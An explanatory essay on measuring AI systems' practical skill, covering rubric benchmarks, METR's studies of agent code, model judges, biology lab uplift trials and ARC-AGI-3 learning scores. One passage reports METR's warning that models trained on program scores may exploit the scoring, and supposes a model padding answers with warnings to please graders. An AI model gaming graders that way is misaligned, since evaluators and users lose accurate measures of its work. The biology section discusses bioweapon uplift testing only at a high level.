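Comparative judgement also doesn't show whether any of the work is good enough. As in item response theory, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and repair A could come first even if all three repairs left the duplicates in the table. An evaluator can address this by adding a reference repair that engineers have agreed is barely acceptable and reporting scores relative to it. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable, but only for the reference repair.

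The most common measure of reliability for comparative judgement, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the spread in scores is real rather than error. Some software saves comparisons by using earlier results to choose each new pair, which can inflate the figure. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* showed by simulation that it can exceed 0.8 even when judges choose at random. Jones and Davies therefore advise pairing work at random. They also describe a more direct check, splitting the judges into two groups to see whether both produce the same scale. In one case, two groups judged 18 test answers separately and their scores correlated at 0.90.

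They also describe how to find and remove judges whose choices don't fit the scale. This helps if a judge was careless, but the judge who disagrees may be the only engineer who noticed that the crude fix will one day delete a real sale. Removing her would make the scale more reliable but less accurate. Agreement between judges is much better established than accuracy. *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), by researchers at England's exam regulator, reports that little research has compared the method's results with those of traditional statistical methods for aligning the standards of different exams.

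### Rubrics with thousands of criteria

AI evaluations often use far more detailed criteria than a medical examiner could check in ten minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presents 750 written research tasks, such as reconciling conflicting results or designing an experiment. The 173 scientists who wrote them had experience in biotechnology or pharmaceutical companies. Each task has its own rubric, and its criteria, 25 on average, reward specific claims, calculations, justifications and warnings. An answer passes if it earns 70% of the marks.

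OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. The average rubric score also gives credit for partly correct work. On 109 of the tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time but earned at least half the marks on average. OpenAI explains that models often find the relevant evidence but then miss a key constraint or leave a calculation incomplete.

This format can have the same weakness as the OSCE. If a task has 25 equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets 18 of them passes with 72%, even though failing one of the other seven could ruin the experiment. Making the essential criteria compulsory would prevent this, provided that the scientists who write the rubric can identify them in advance.

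OpenAI asked 453 other scientists to review the benchmark, and 98% agreed that the tasks test and grade the right skills. This strongly supports the choice of tasks and criteria, but it doesn't establish that a rubric score matches the verdict an expert would reach after reading the whole answer. A rubric with 25 sensible criteria could still give high marks to an answer that no scientist would act on. To check whether the two agree, an evaluator has to score the same answers with the rubric and have experts judge each one as a whole.

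### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

METR has made this kind of comparison for software, using automatic tests instead of the rubric. In its 2025 study, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

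METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts and found that none had code a project could accept as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one didn't do what the task required.

The researchers also estimated how long a person would need to make each attempt acceptable. For the four that had passed, the average was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work had taken. METR calls these estimates very rough, but the measure is useful because it gives a graded score in units that matter to a company, and nobody has to decide how many points good documentation is worth.

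Four attempts reviewed by METR's own staff are weak evidence, but METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study. Pull requests (PRs) are proposed changes to a program's code, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark made from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, mixed with 47 that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

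The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR treated this as the ceiling and divided every model's result by it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average than they did on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

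Dividing by 68% corrects for good work that maintainers wrongly reject but not for bad work that they wrongly accept, and that omission makes the models look better than they are. But the human changes had already been through review once, and METR admits that the maintainers may have recognised some of them. That would raise the ceiling and make the models look worse. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

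The 68% figure also means that the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes, all of which their own projects had once accepted. Their graded scores show that they mostly objected to finishing touches. When METR asked how far each human change had got towards being acceptable, the average answer was 90%, and about 85% of the changes scored at least 80%. When METR counted any change that scored above 80% as a pass, the gap between the maintainers' judgements and the automatic tests stayed almost the same, so fussiness about the last details doesn't explain why the models did worse with the maintainers than on the tests.

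The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection, and these reasons show improvements that a single pass rate would not. They accepted only a slightly larger share of changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus's failures were less serious because the code passed the tests and the maintainers rejected it only for poor quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in quality, which automatic tests largely miss.

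These results don't show that models are incapable of work that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so current models may do better. METR found weak evidence that scores from maintainers were rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than scores from tests. That difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

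### Models as judges

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a language model apply a rubric or choose the better of two answers. Whether this works depends on how often the model agrees with experts, especially on difficult cases.

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 openly available models grade students' short answers to science questions. Each model saw the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, and chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "contradictory" or "partially correct". The researchers compared these labels with human experts' labels. They then used item response theory to estimate how difficult each answer was to grade, treating the models as test-takers and the students' answers as test questions.

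Of the models the researchers highlight, the most robust correctly labelled only 17% of the hardest fifth of one collection of answers, and the least robust only 2%. Random labelling would get 20% right. This sounds worse than it is, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own mistakes. The hardest fifth consists largely of answers that most of the models got wrong, so accuracy there was bound to be low.

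As answers became harder to grade, the models increasingly labelled them "partially correct", whether the experts had called them correct, contradictory or irrelevant. When an answer was only partly correct, the models often called it correct. A rubric with a middle category may therefore produce many middling scores that reflect the judge's uncertainty more than the quality of the work. Adding more judges like these wouldn't help much if they all tend to make this mistake.

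The difficult answers also tended to differ more from the reference answer and from what other students wrote. This is a problem for measuring practised skill, because such a judge may mark down an agent that takes an unforeseen approach, much as experienced doctors lose marks on a checklist. The models in this study were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger judges may grade unusual work better.

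Expert-written criteria brought the model judges in the LH-Bench study closer to agreement, but judges who agree can still share a bias. Both people and models may prefer an answer because it is longer, sounds more confident or has a neater layout. An evaluator can measure this by giving judges two versions of the same answer that differ only in length or style, and can show each pair in both orders to check whether a judge favours the first answer.

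Training makes any such bias more serious. In 2025, METR expected models to do better on work that programs can score, partly because developers increasingly use such scores to train them. It warned that pursuing these scores could lead models to exploit the scoring without becoming more useful. The same could happen with a rubric or a model judge. GPT-Rosalind scored 44.8% on LifeSciBench tasks that call for handling uncertainty and adding warnings, while GPT-5.5 scored 29.3%. The gain may come from better scientific judgement, but a model could also raise its score by learning that graders like warnings and adding plenty of them. The rubric score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Experts who read the answers without seeing the rubric would be more likely to notice unnecessary warnings.

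### Skill or polish

Expert judgement can find faults that automatic tests miss. METR's reviewers found that one of the four attempts that had passed the tests in 2025 didn't do its job, and in the later study the maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. But many of the other objections concerned style and a particular project's conventions. Following those conventions is part of a developer's job on a large shared program, though it matters less for a script that one person will run once.

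An evaluator can test whether presentation sways judges by asking engineers to choose between a sound repair with untidy code and a tidy one that wrongly deletes identical rows. If they usually choose the tidy one, their preferences are a poor guide to skill at repairing pipelines. If they choose the sound one, even when the tidy one comes with a confident explanation, the evaluator has good reason to trust their judgement of repairs with faults that nobody planted.

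Later results are a stronger but slower test. In *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency*, de Montbrun, Louridas and Grantcharov followed up 133 University of Toronto residents who had taken an eight-station OSATS between 2002 and 2012, and concluded that passing can predict future performance. Such a study is most convincing when the later measure is an outcome such as patients' recovery, rather than another examiner's opinion. For software, researchers could put accepted repairs into use and count how many fail within a year. If the repairs that engineers rated highly fail less often than others that passed the same tests, the engineers must have noticed something the tests didn't measure.

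Current evidence suggests that expert judges can rank work fairly reliably without first explaining what makes it good. Their rankings capture a useful part of the tacit knowledge that a rubric leaves out. But the judges assess only the work in front of them, so the evaluator still needs to test the system with repeated attempts and varied faults.

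## Testing by doing: the case of laboratory skill

Language models can't handle laboratory equipment, so most tests of their biology laboratory skill are written. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but explaining a procedure doesn't require the skill to carry it out. Developers and governments want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. If good answers don't lead to success in the laboratory, written scores may overstate that risk.

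### Four levels and three kinds of tacit knowledge

In 1990 the medical educator George Miller divided the assessment of doctors into four levels. At the lowest, a student *knows* the facts. At the next, she *knows how* to use them, for example to choose a treatment for a patient described on paper. At the third, she *shows how* by treating an actor or a simulated patient while an examiner watches. The highest level is what she *does* with real patients in everyday practice.

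A student can demonstrate Miller's "knows how" with pen and paper, so it is not know-how in Ryle's sense. She demonstrates that only when she "shows how", as candidates do at the stations of a clinical examination.

The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge, Polanyi's term for what people know but can't fully tell, into three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, because they keep it secret, find it too obvious to mention or don't realise that others lack it.
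- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. Cycling in traffic requires it, because the cyclist has to know what local drivers expect.

Laboratory work depends on steady hands, a shared sense of which results the field would trust, and sometimes a trick that the team never put in its paper. Test formats differ in how much of this they can measure.

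| Test format | Highest of Miller's levels | Tacit knowledge it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about facts | Knows | Hardly any |
| Written troubleshooting and planning | Knows how | Relational, and some collective |
| A set task in a prepared laboratory | Shows how | Relational and somatic |
| Records of ordinary work over months | Does | All three |

A written question with a photograph can also test a little trained perception, such as telling healthy cells from sick ones by eye.

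### Written tests of practical knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, 172 of which require images. Virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model's results on only the 107 text questions and warns readers not to treat them as results on the whole test. The omitted image questions may well be the closest to bench work, where a virologist often has to judge a culture by looking at it.

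*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,900 tasks, many of which involve finding information in papers and databases. The 125 troubleshooting tasks come closer to laboratory skill. For each one, a biologist with a PhD or working towards one took a real protocol, introduced an error that would make the experiment clearly fail, and described the failure. The model has to identify the error. Another 14 tasks require a complete plan for assembling DNA, which a program checks by simulation.

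Models from late 2025 scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on its predecessor, which used multiple-choice questions. Laurent and colleagues give no human scores for the new tasks, and they acknowledge that the tasks leave out bench work and the weeks of repeated attempts that real research takes. A planted error is easy to score, but it tests only part of troubleshooting, because a real failure can have two causes, one masking the other, as in the broken pipeline.

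*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is based on changes that scientists using Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work, made when they adapted published protocols to their own experiments. The researchers turned these changes into 149 questions with weighted rubrics. At least two biologists with doctorates and three years' experience reviewed each question. This method can capture some relational knowledge, because it records adjustments that never reached the published protocols.

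Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Taking the best of ten answers raised Claude Opus 5's score to 75.3%, but a novice may not be able to tell which answer is best. A language model marked the answers. When Claude Opus 5 re-marked a sample, it raised its own score by 11 points and the average score by 6, but it ranked first either way. Sivakumar and colleagues didn't test any people, so nobody knows whether a working scientist would score above or below 59%.

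After an informal look at the failures, they report that models did worse on questions that required judging which approach an expert would think most likely or best. They see this as a lack of tacit knowledge or intuition. Another possible reason is that some of the scientists' choices depended on the materials and instruments they had, which the models couldn't ask about.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon 2026), a separate test despite its name, gave agents the records of real projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. Across 20 such decisions, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Ryle's bad chess player similarly knows the maxims but has trouble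 applying them. The test is small, and its criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, though another choice might have been just as good.

### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit, reports that language models now outperform human experts on many written tests of biological knowledge. In the summer of 2025 it ran a randomised trial to test whether such models help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results.

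The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main methods. All took a four-hour course in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no language models.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They worked alone, chose their own materials and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant belonged to.

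The main measure, fixed in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved this, so two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

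| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The difference in growing cells just missed statistical significance, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% against 63%). But the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so this could easily be a chance result.

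The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on its main measure. Hong and colleagues had designed it expecting 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What the finer analyses add

Someone who grew cells and assembled DNA but produced no virus counts as a failure on the main measure, just like someone who did nothing. Hong and colleagues therefore ran two further analyses.

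One analysis pooled the passes and failures from all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It still uses pass-or-fail results, but several per person instead of one.

The other analysis was graded. The researchers divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. The model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

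Both analyses are more informative than the main measure because many more people pass a single task or an early step than finish everything. One or two lucky participants therefore have less influence on the result.

Neither analysis establishes that models help. The interval for the pooled estimate includes anything from a reduction of a quarter to more than a doubling, and there is about a one-in-seven chance that models made no difference or hindered people. The researchers also added the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The 21 steps are not independent pieces of evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. Getting further may also not lead to finishing, since in assembling DNA the model group was ahead at every step except the last.

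Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks doesn't reliably predict how many people will complete them all. If success at the three core tasks were independent, about 2% of the model group and 1% of the other group would have completed all three. In fact 5% and 7% did, so the same few people tended to succeed at everything, partly because participants had to grow cells before they could attempt the virus.

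Because the researchers had recorded measured quantities, they could also correct the passing threshold for virus production, which was too high for the amounts of material they had supplied. They lowered it to a fifth of its original value after the trial, before anyone analysing the results knew who had used models.

### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

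On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model had finished. The paper reports three for the other group, but its own counts add up to two.

An expert also helped anyone in either group who got stuck. That help may have hidden some of the model's effect, and it means the trial doesn't show what novices can do without a teacher.

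Romero-Severson and colleagues offer the trial mainly as a lesson in design. They recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one, using measurements that don't depend on an observer's opinion, and choosing a procedure that very few people can complete without a model. The Active Site trial shows that people must also be able to complete the procedure with help, or it can't reveal the help's effect. Only 7% of its internet-only group finished, but hardly anyone in the other group did either.

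They also argue that such studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance. In early tests, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with audio and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Observation of this kind can explain why people fail, but a government that wants to know how much a model raises the number who succeed still needs a larger trial.

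### The model's skill and the skill it adds

Written tests measure what a model can do by itself. The two trials measured "uplift", the difference a model makes to what a person can do. A model that gives excellent answers adds little if a novice asks the wrong questions or can't tell when a reply is wrong, while a mediocre model may still help her get started. Uplift also depends on what she would use without the model, which in both trials was the internet.

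Uplift can be much larger on written tasks than in laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a study in which 57 novices did written tasks. Their accuracy was 4.16 times as high with models of roughly the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. The people, tasks and measures differed, so 4.16 is not directly comparable with the laboratory trial's 1.4. Still, the upper end of the interval in the laboratory trial was only 2.62.

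How novices used the models may explain part of this difference. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although much of the work depended on what they could see. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more skill than a four-hour course provides.

An evaluator can measure a model's own laboratory skill by connecting it to robots. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments and an automated laboratory ran them. The project cut the cost of making one protein from a previous best of $698 per gram to $422. However, people chose the problem and set the limits. The largest improvement came when they gave GPT-5 internet access and data tools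 and switched to better materials at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate GPT-5's contribution. Because robots did the handling, the project tested GPT-5's decisions rather than any physical skill.

### Tacit knowledge as a barrier

People drew opposite conclusions from the Active Site trial. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, reports that some thought the trial confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were simply not good enough.

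Some evidence supports the first view. Models that did well on written tests made little visible difference to completion. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Trained researchers seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

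The results for separate tasks fit this view less well. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, and 55% of the internet-only group managed it, even though it was expected to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. Models often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA, although that task involves much more planning that a model could do on a computer.

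Rodriguez and colleagues, from the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The original scoring of the DNA task gave 56 people in the model group full credit for requesting the right materials, even though many of them had requested several alternatives that included the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so the scoring made it look as if most had failed for lack of manual skill.

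According to the notebooks, only 29 people used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of these, 12 succeeded and 17 failed, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%. The original scoring implied 21% (12 in 56). The 41% figure may overestimate how many of the others would have succeeded with better advice, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

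Bad advice and lack of practical skill both seem to have held people back. Many novices learned to grow cells without a teacher or a language model, so the trial gives little reason to treat tacit knowledge as a fixed barrier. It gives only weak evidence that models can coach people through the remaining difficulties.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and give better answers to badly worded questions. These improvements make a larger effect more plausible, but better advice is not evidence that novices succeed more often at the bench. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

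Repeating the Active Site trial with the same main measure would take many more people. If 7% finish without a model, researchers would need roughly 250 participants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

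## Measuring improvement with practice

The novices in the Active Site trial started with almost no laboratory experience, so those who grew human cells must have learned how during the trial. An evaluator can't conclude the same about an AI agent that completes a task, because the agent may have known how before its first attempt.

Suppose two agents each repair five broken pipelines for the same chain of shops. They keep notes between repairs, and engineers score each repair out of 100.

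| Repair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Agent B | 65 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Both agents finish on 70, so the final score doesn't help a company choose between them. Agent A learned most of its skill during the test, whereas Agent B already had it at the start. A company with typical pipelines should choose B, which does good work from the first day. A company with unusual systems might do better with A, because B's knowledge may not cover them and B's steady scores are no evidence that it can learn.

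Researchers usually run such tests with the model's weights fixed, so an agent can improve only through its context or its notes.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program that can beat every human player may still be unable to learn draughts.

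Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this measure, if two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent. Tasks count for more when they are less like what the system already knew. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to define artificial general intelligence as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for.

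This is hard to apply to language models because nobody can measure how much relevant knowledge a model has absorbed. Chollet's own tests are meant to avoid this problem by using tasks that need very little knowledge. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical.

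Developers can still prepare a model for such puzzles by training it on huge numbers of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, gives a reason to suspect this happened. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although its instructions didn't mention the test or list which colour each number represented.

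### The human learning curve

People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom collected results from a wide range of tasks and found that the time people needed usually followed a "power law of practice":

*T* = *B* × *N*^(−α)

Here *T* is the time taken on the *N*th attempt, *B* is the time taken on the first, and α describes how fast the person learns. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion. If an engineer's first repair takes 60 minutes and α is 0.3, her second takes 49 minutes, her fourth 40 and her eighth 32.

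Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000) that the evidence for the power law of practice came from averages over many people. They fitted curves to individual learners in 40 sets of data, and an exponential curve fitted better than a power curve. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same proportion of the time that practice can still save.

Averaging can make exponential learners look like power-law learners. Suppose two trainees each waste 100 minutes on their first repair. With each further repair, one halves her wasted time and the other cuts his by 10%. Their average wasted time falls by 30% on the second repair, 24% on the third and 19% on the fourth. This shrinking percentage resembles a power law, even though each trainee improves at a constant rate.

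Individual learning can also be less smooth than either curve. Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998) found that people's times on arithmetic problems fitted the power law better when the researchers plotted each solution strategy separately, since switching to a better strategy changes the curve. An agent that suddenly works out why the dates fail may also jump from poor repairs to good ones. Averaging over many agents can hide such jumps, as it can hide sudden gains between model sizes.

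### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a first encounter

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player has to learn what the actions do and how to win by trial and error. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

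The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes without penalty. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions people needed by the number the agent needed and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

Ten members of the public try each game, and the human figure for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it. The score for the game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and unfinished levels score zero.

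For example, suppose an agent takes as many actions as people do on levels 1 and 2, twice as many on level 3, and 1.5 times as many on level 4, but never finishes level 5.

| Level | Agent's actions compared with people's | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2 times | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 0.44 | 4 | 1.78 |
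| 5 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 5.53 |

The agent scores 5.53 out of 15, or 37%. A pass-or-fail rule would give it 0, and counting completed levels would give it 80%. Weighting the levels lowers that 80% to 67%, penalizing extra actions lowers it to 48%, and squaring lowers it to 37%.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives reasons for each of these choices. Early levels count for less because they serve as tutorials, and an agent pressing keys at random can sometimes pass them. The foundation scores each level separately so that a long level doesn't outweigh the short ones. Squaring penalises agents that find the answer by trying everything.

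The drawback is that one number now mixes how far the agent got with how quickly it learned. An agent that finishes every level with three times the human number of actions scores 11%. One that matches the human pace on two levels of five and then gets stuck scores 20%, although many people would say it learned less.

An agent that needs 50% more actions than people still scores 44%. A forum commenter, momom2, therefore overstates the problem in complaining that the score is close to a binary measure of whether the agent matches the best human. The complaint was a fairer criticism of the original rules, which compared agents with the second-best player.

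The foundation changed those rules on 14 April 2026. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the median player replaced the second-best player as the human baseline, and the cap on each level's score rose from 1 to 1.15 times that baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old baseline a single unlucky choice could dominate a player's score. Players who easily beat the baseline on all but one level also scored below 100%, because their good levels couldn't make up for the bad one.

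How the new cap works isn't entirely clear. The paper's formula limits the ratio of actions to 1.15 *before* squaring, so a level could score up to 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%, which means that the limit applies after squaring. The changelog calls it a "per-level score cap", which fits the text better. Banwait (2026), who built an agent for the test, also applies the limit after squaring in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*.

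The difference can matter for strong agents. Suppose an agent beats people by at least 13% on the first four of five levels, then needs 1.5 times as many actions as they do on the last. The agent scores 91% if the limit applies after squaring. If it applies before squaring, the extra credit from the early levels raises the score to 100%, the maximum for any game. The 37% in the earlier example is the same under both rules.

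### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of any AI system at the test's release in March 2026. The foundation stops a run when the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that completed every level at that limit would score 4%, so Opus 4.6 must have failed nearly all the levels that carry much weight.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*, published in July, reports a score of 30.16% for that model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models.

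The gap between the two may be smaller than it looks. Because the score squares efficiency, an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about 63%, which is 37 points below a full score. Unfinished levels may also account for some of the gap.

Other harnesses have made an even bigger difference. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The Duke researchers had built the harness around three public games, and the foundation concludes that scores achieved with such harnesses partly measure the ingenuity of the people who design them.

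*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes the agent write its theory of the game as a computer program. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far and reports any wrong predictions. The agent can search for a plan inside the program without using up actions in the game. If the game then does something the program didn't predict, the harness stops the plan so that the agent can revise its theory.

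On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its usual coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. Zeng and colleagues also tested what each part of Schema contributes, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. It scored 72.9% with the full harness, which keeps the model's theory as a program, and 58.8% when it had to keep its theory in prose. On one game level, it needed 279 actions with the program and 1,219 with prose.

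ARC Prize doesn't accept results on public games as a measure of progress, because designers can study those games in advance. But Schema doesn't seem to depend on knowledge of these particular games. On DiG-bench, a separate set of text games with hidden rules, it raised GPT-6 Astra's wins at the medium reasoning setting from 11 to 19 out of 21.

An agent using Schema still has to discover the rules of each game, so it learns during the test. The harness gives it a method of learning, much as a supervisor might by making a trainee write down a prediction before each experiment. A company that will use the model and harness together can rely on the higher score, but anyone assessing how well the model learns without that help needs the score from the standard harness. The distinction may not last, since the foundation expects developers to build the best general ideas from harnesses into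 their own products.

A harness may also help an agent interpret the board. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game as a grid of numbers, and it used between 200 and 300 actions without finishing. Given a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24. This was a single trial, so the exact figures mean little. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format can't be limiting models, because Opus 4.6 did so well with the Duke harness. However, that harness let the model process the grids with its own code, which may have overcome any difficulty in interpreting them.

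### Twenty games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3 gives one score for both exploring a game and playing it well. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents play the same game repeatedly and records how their scores change. Its 20 text games have hidden rules that are new or contrary to common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't.

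An agent plays each game five times in a row, or ten times if the game is hard, and can use what happened in earlier rounds. It then starts again with no memory of the first series, for three series in all. Li and colleagues express each score as a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible one, and calculate four figures:

- **Peak** is the highest score in a series, averaged over the three series.
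- **Mean** is the average score over all rounds.
- **Gain** is the average of the last few rounds minus the average of the first few, using two rounds at each end of a five-round series and three at each end of a ten-round series.
- **Slope** is the number of points gained per round, according to a straight line fitted to the scores.

The agents that repaired five pipelines both have a peak of 70. Agent A has a mean of 46, a gain of 40 and a slope of 13, while Agent B has a mean of 69, a gain of 2.5 and a slope of 1.

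| | Peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
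| Best human record in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Average human participant | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

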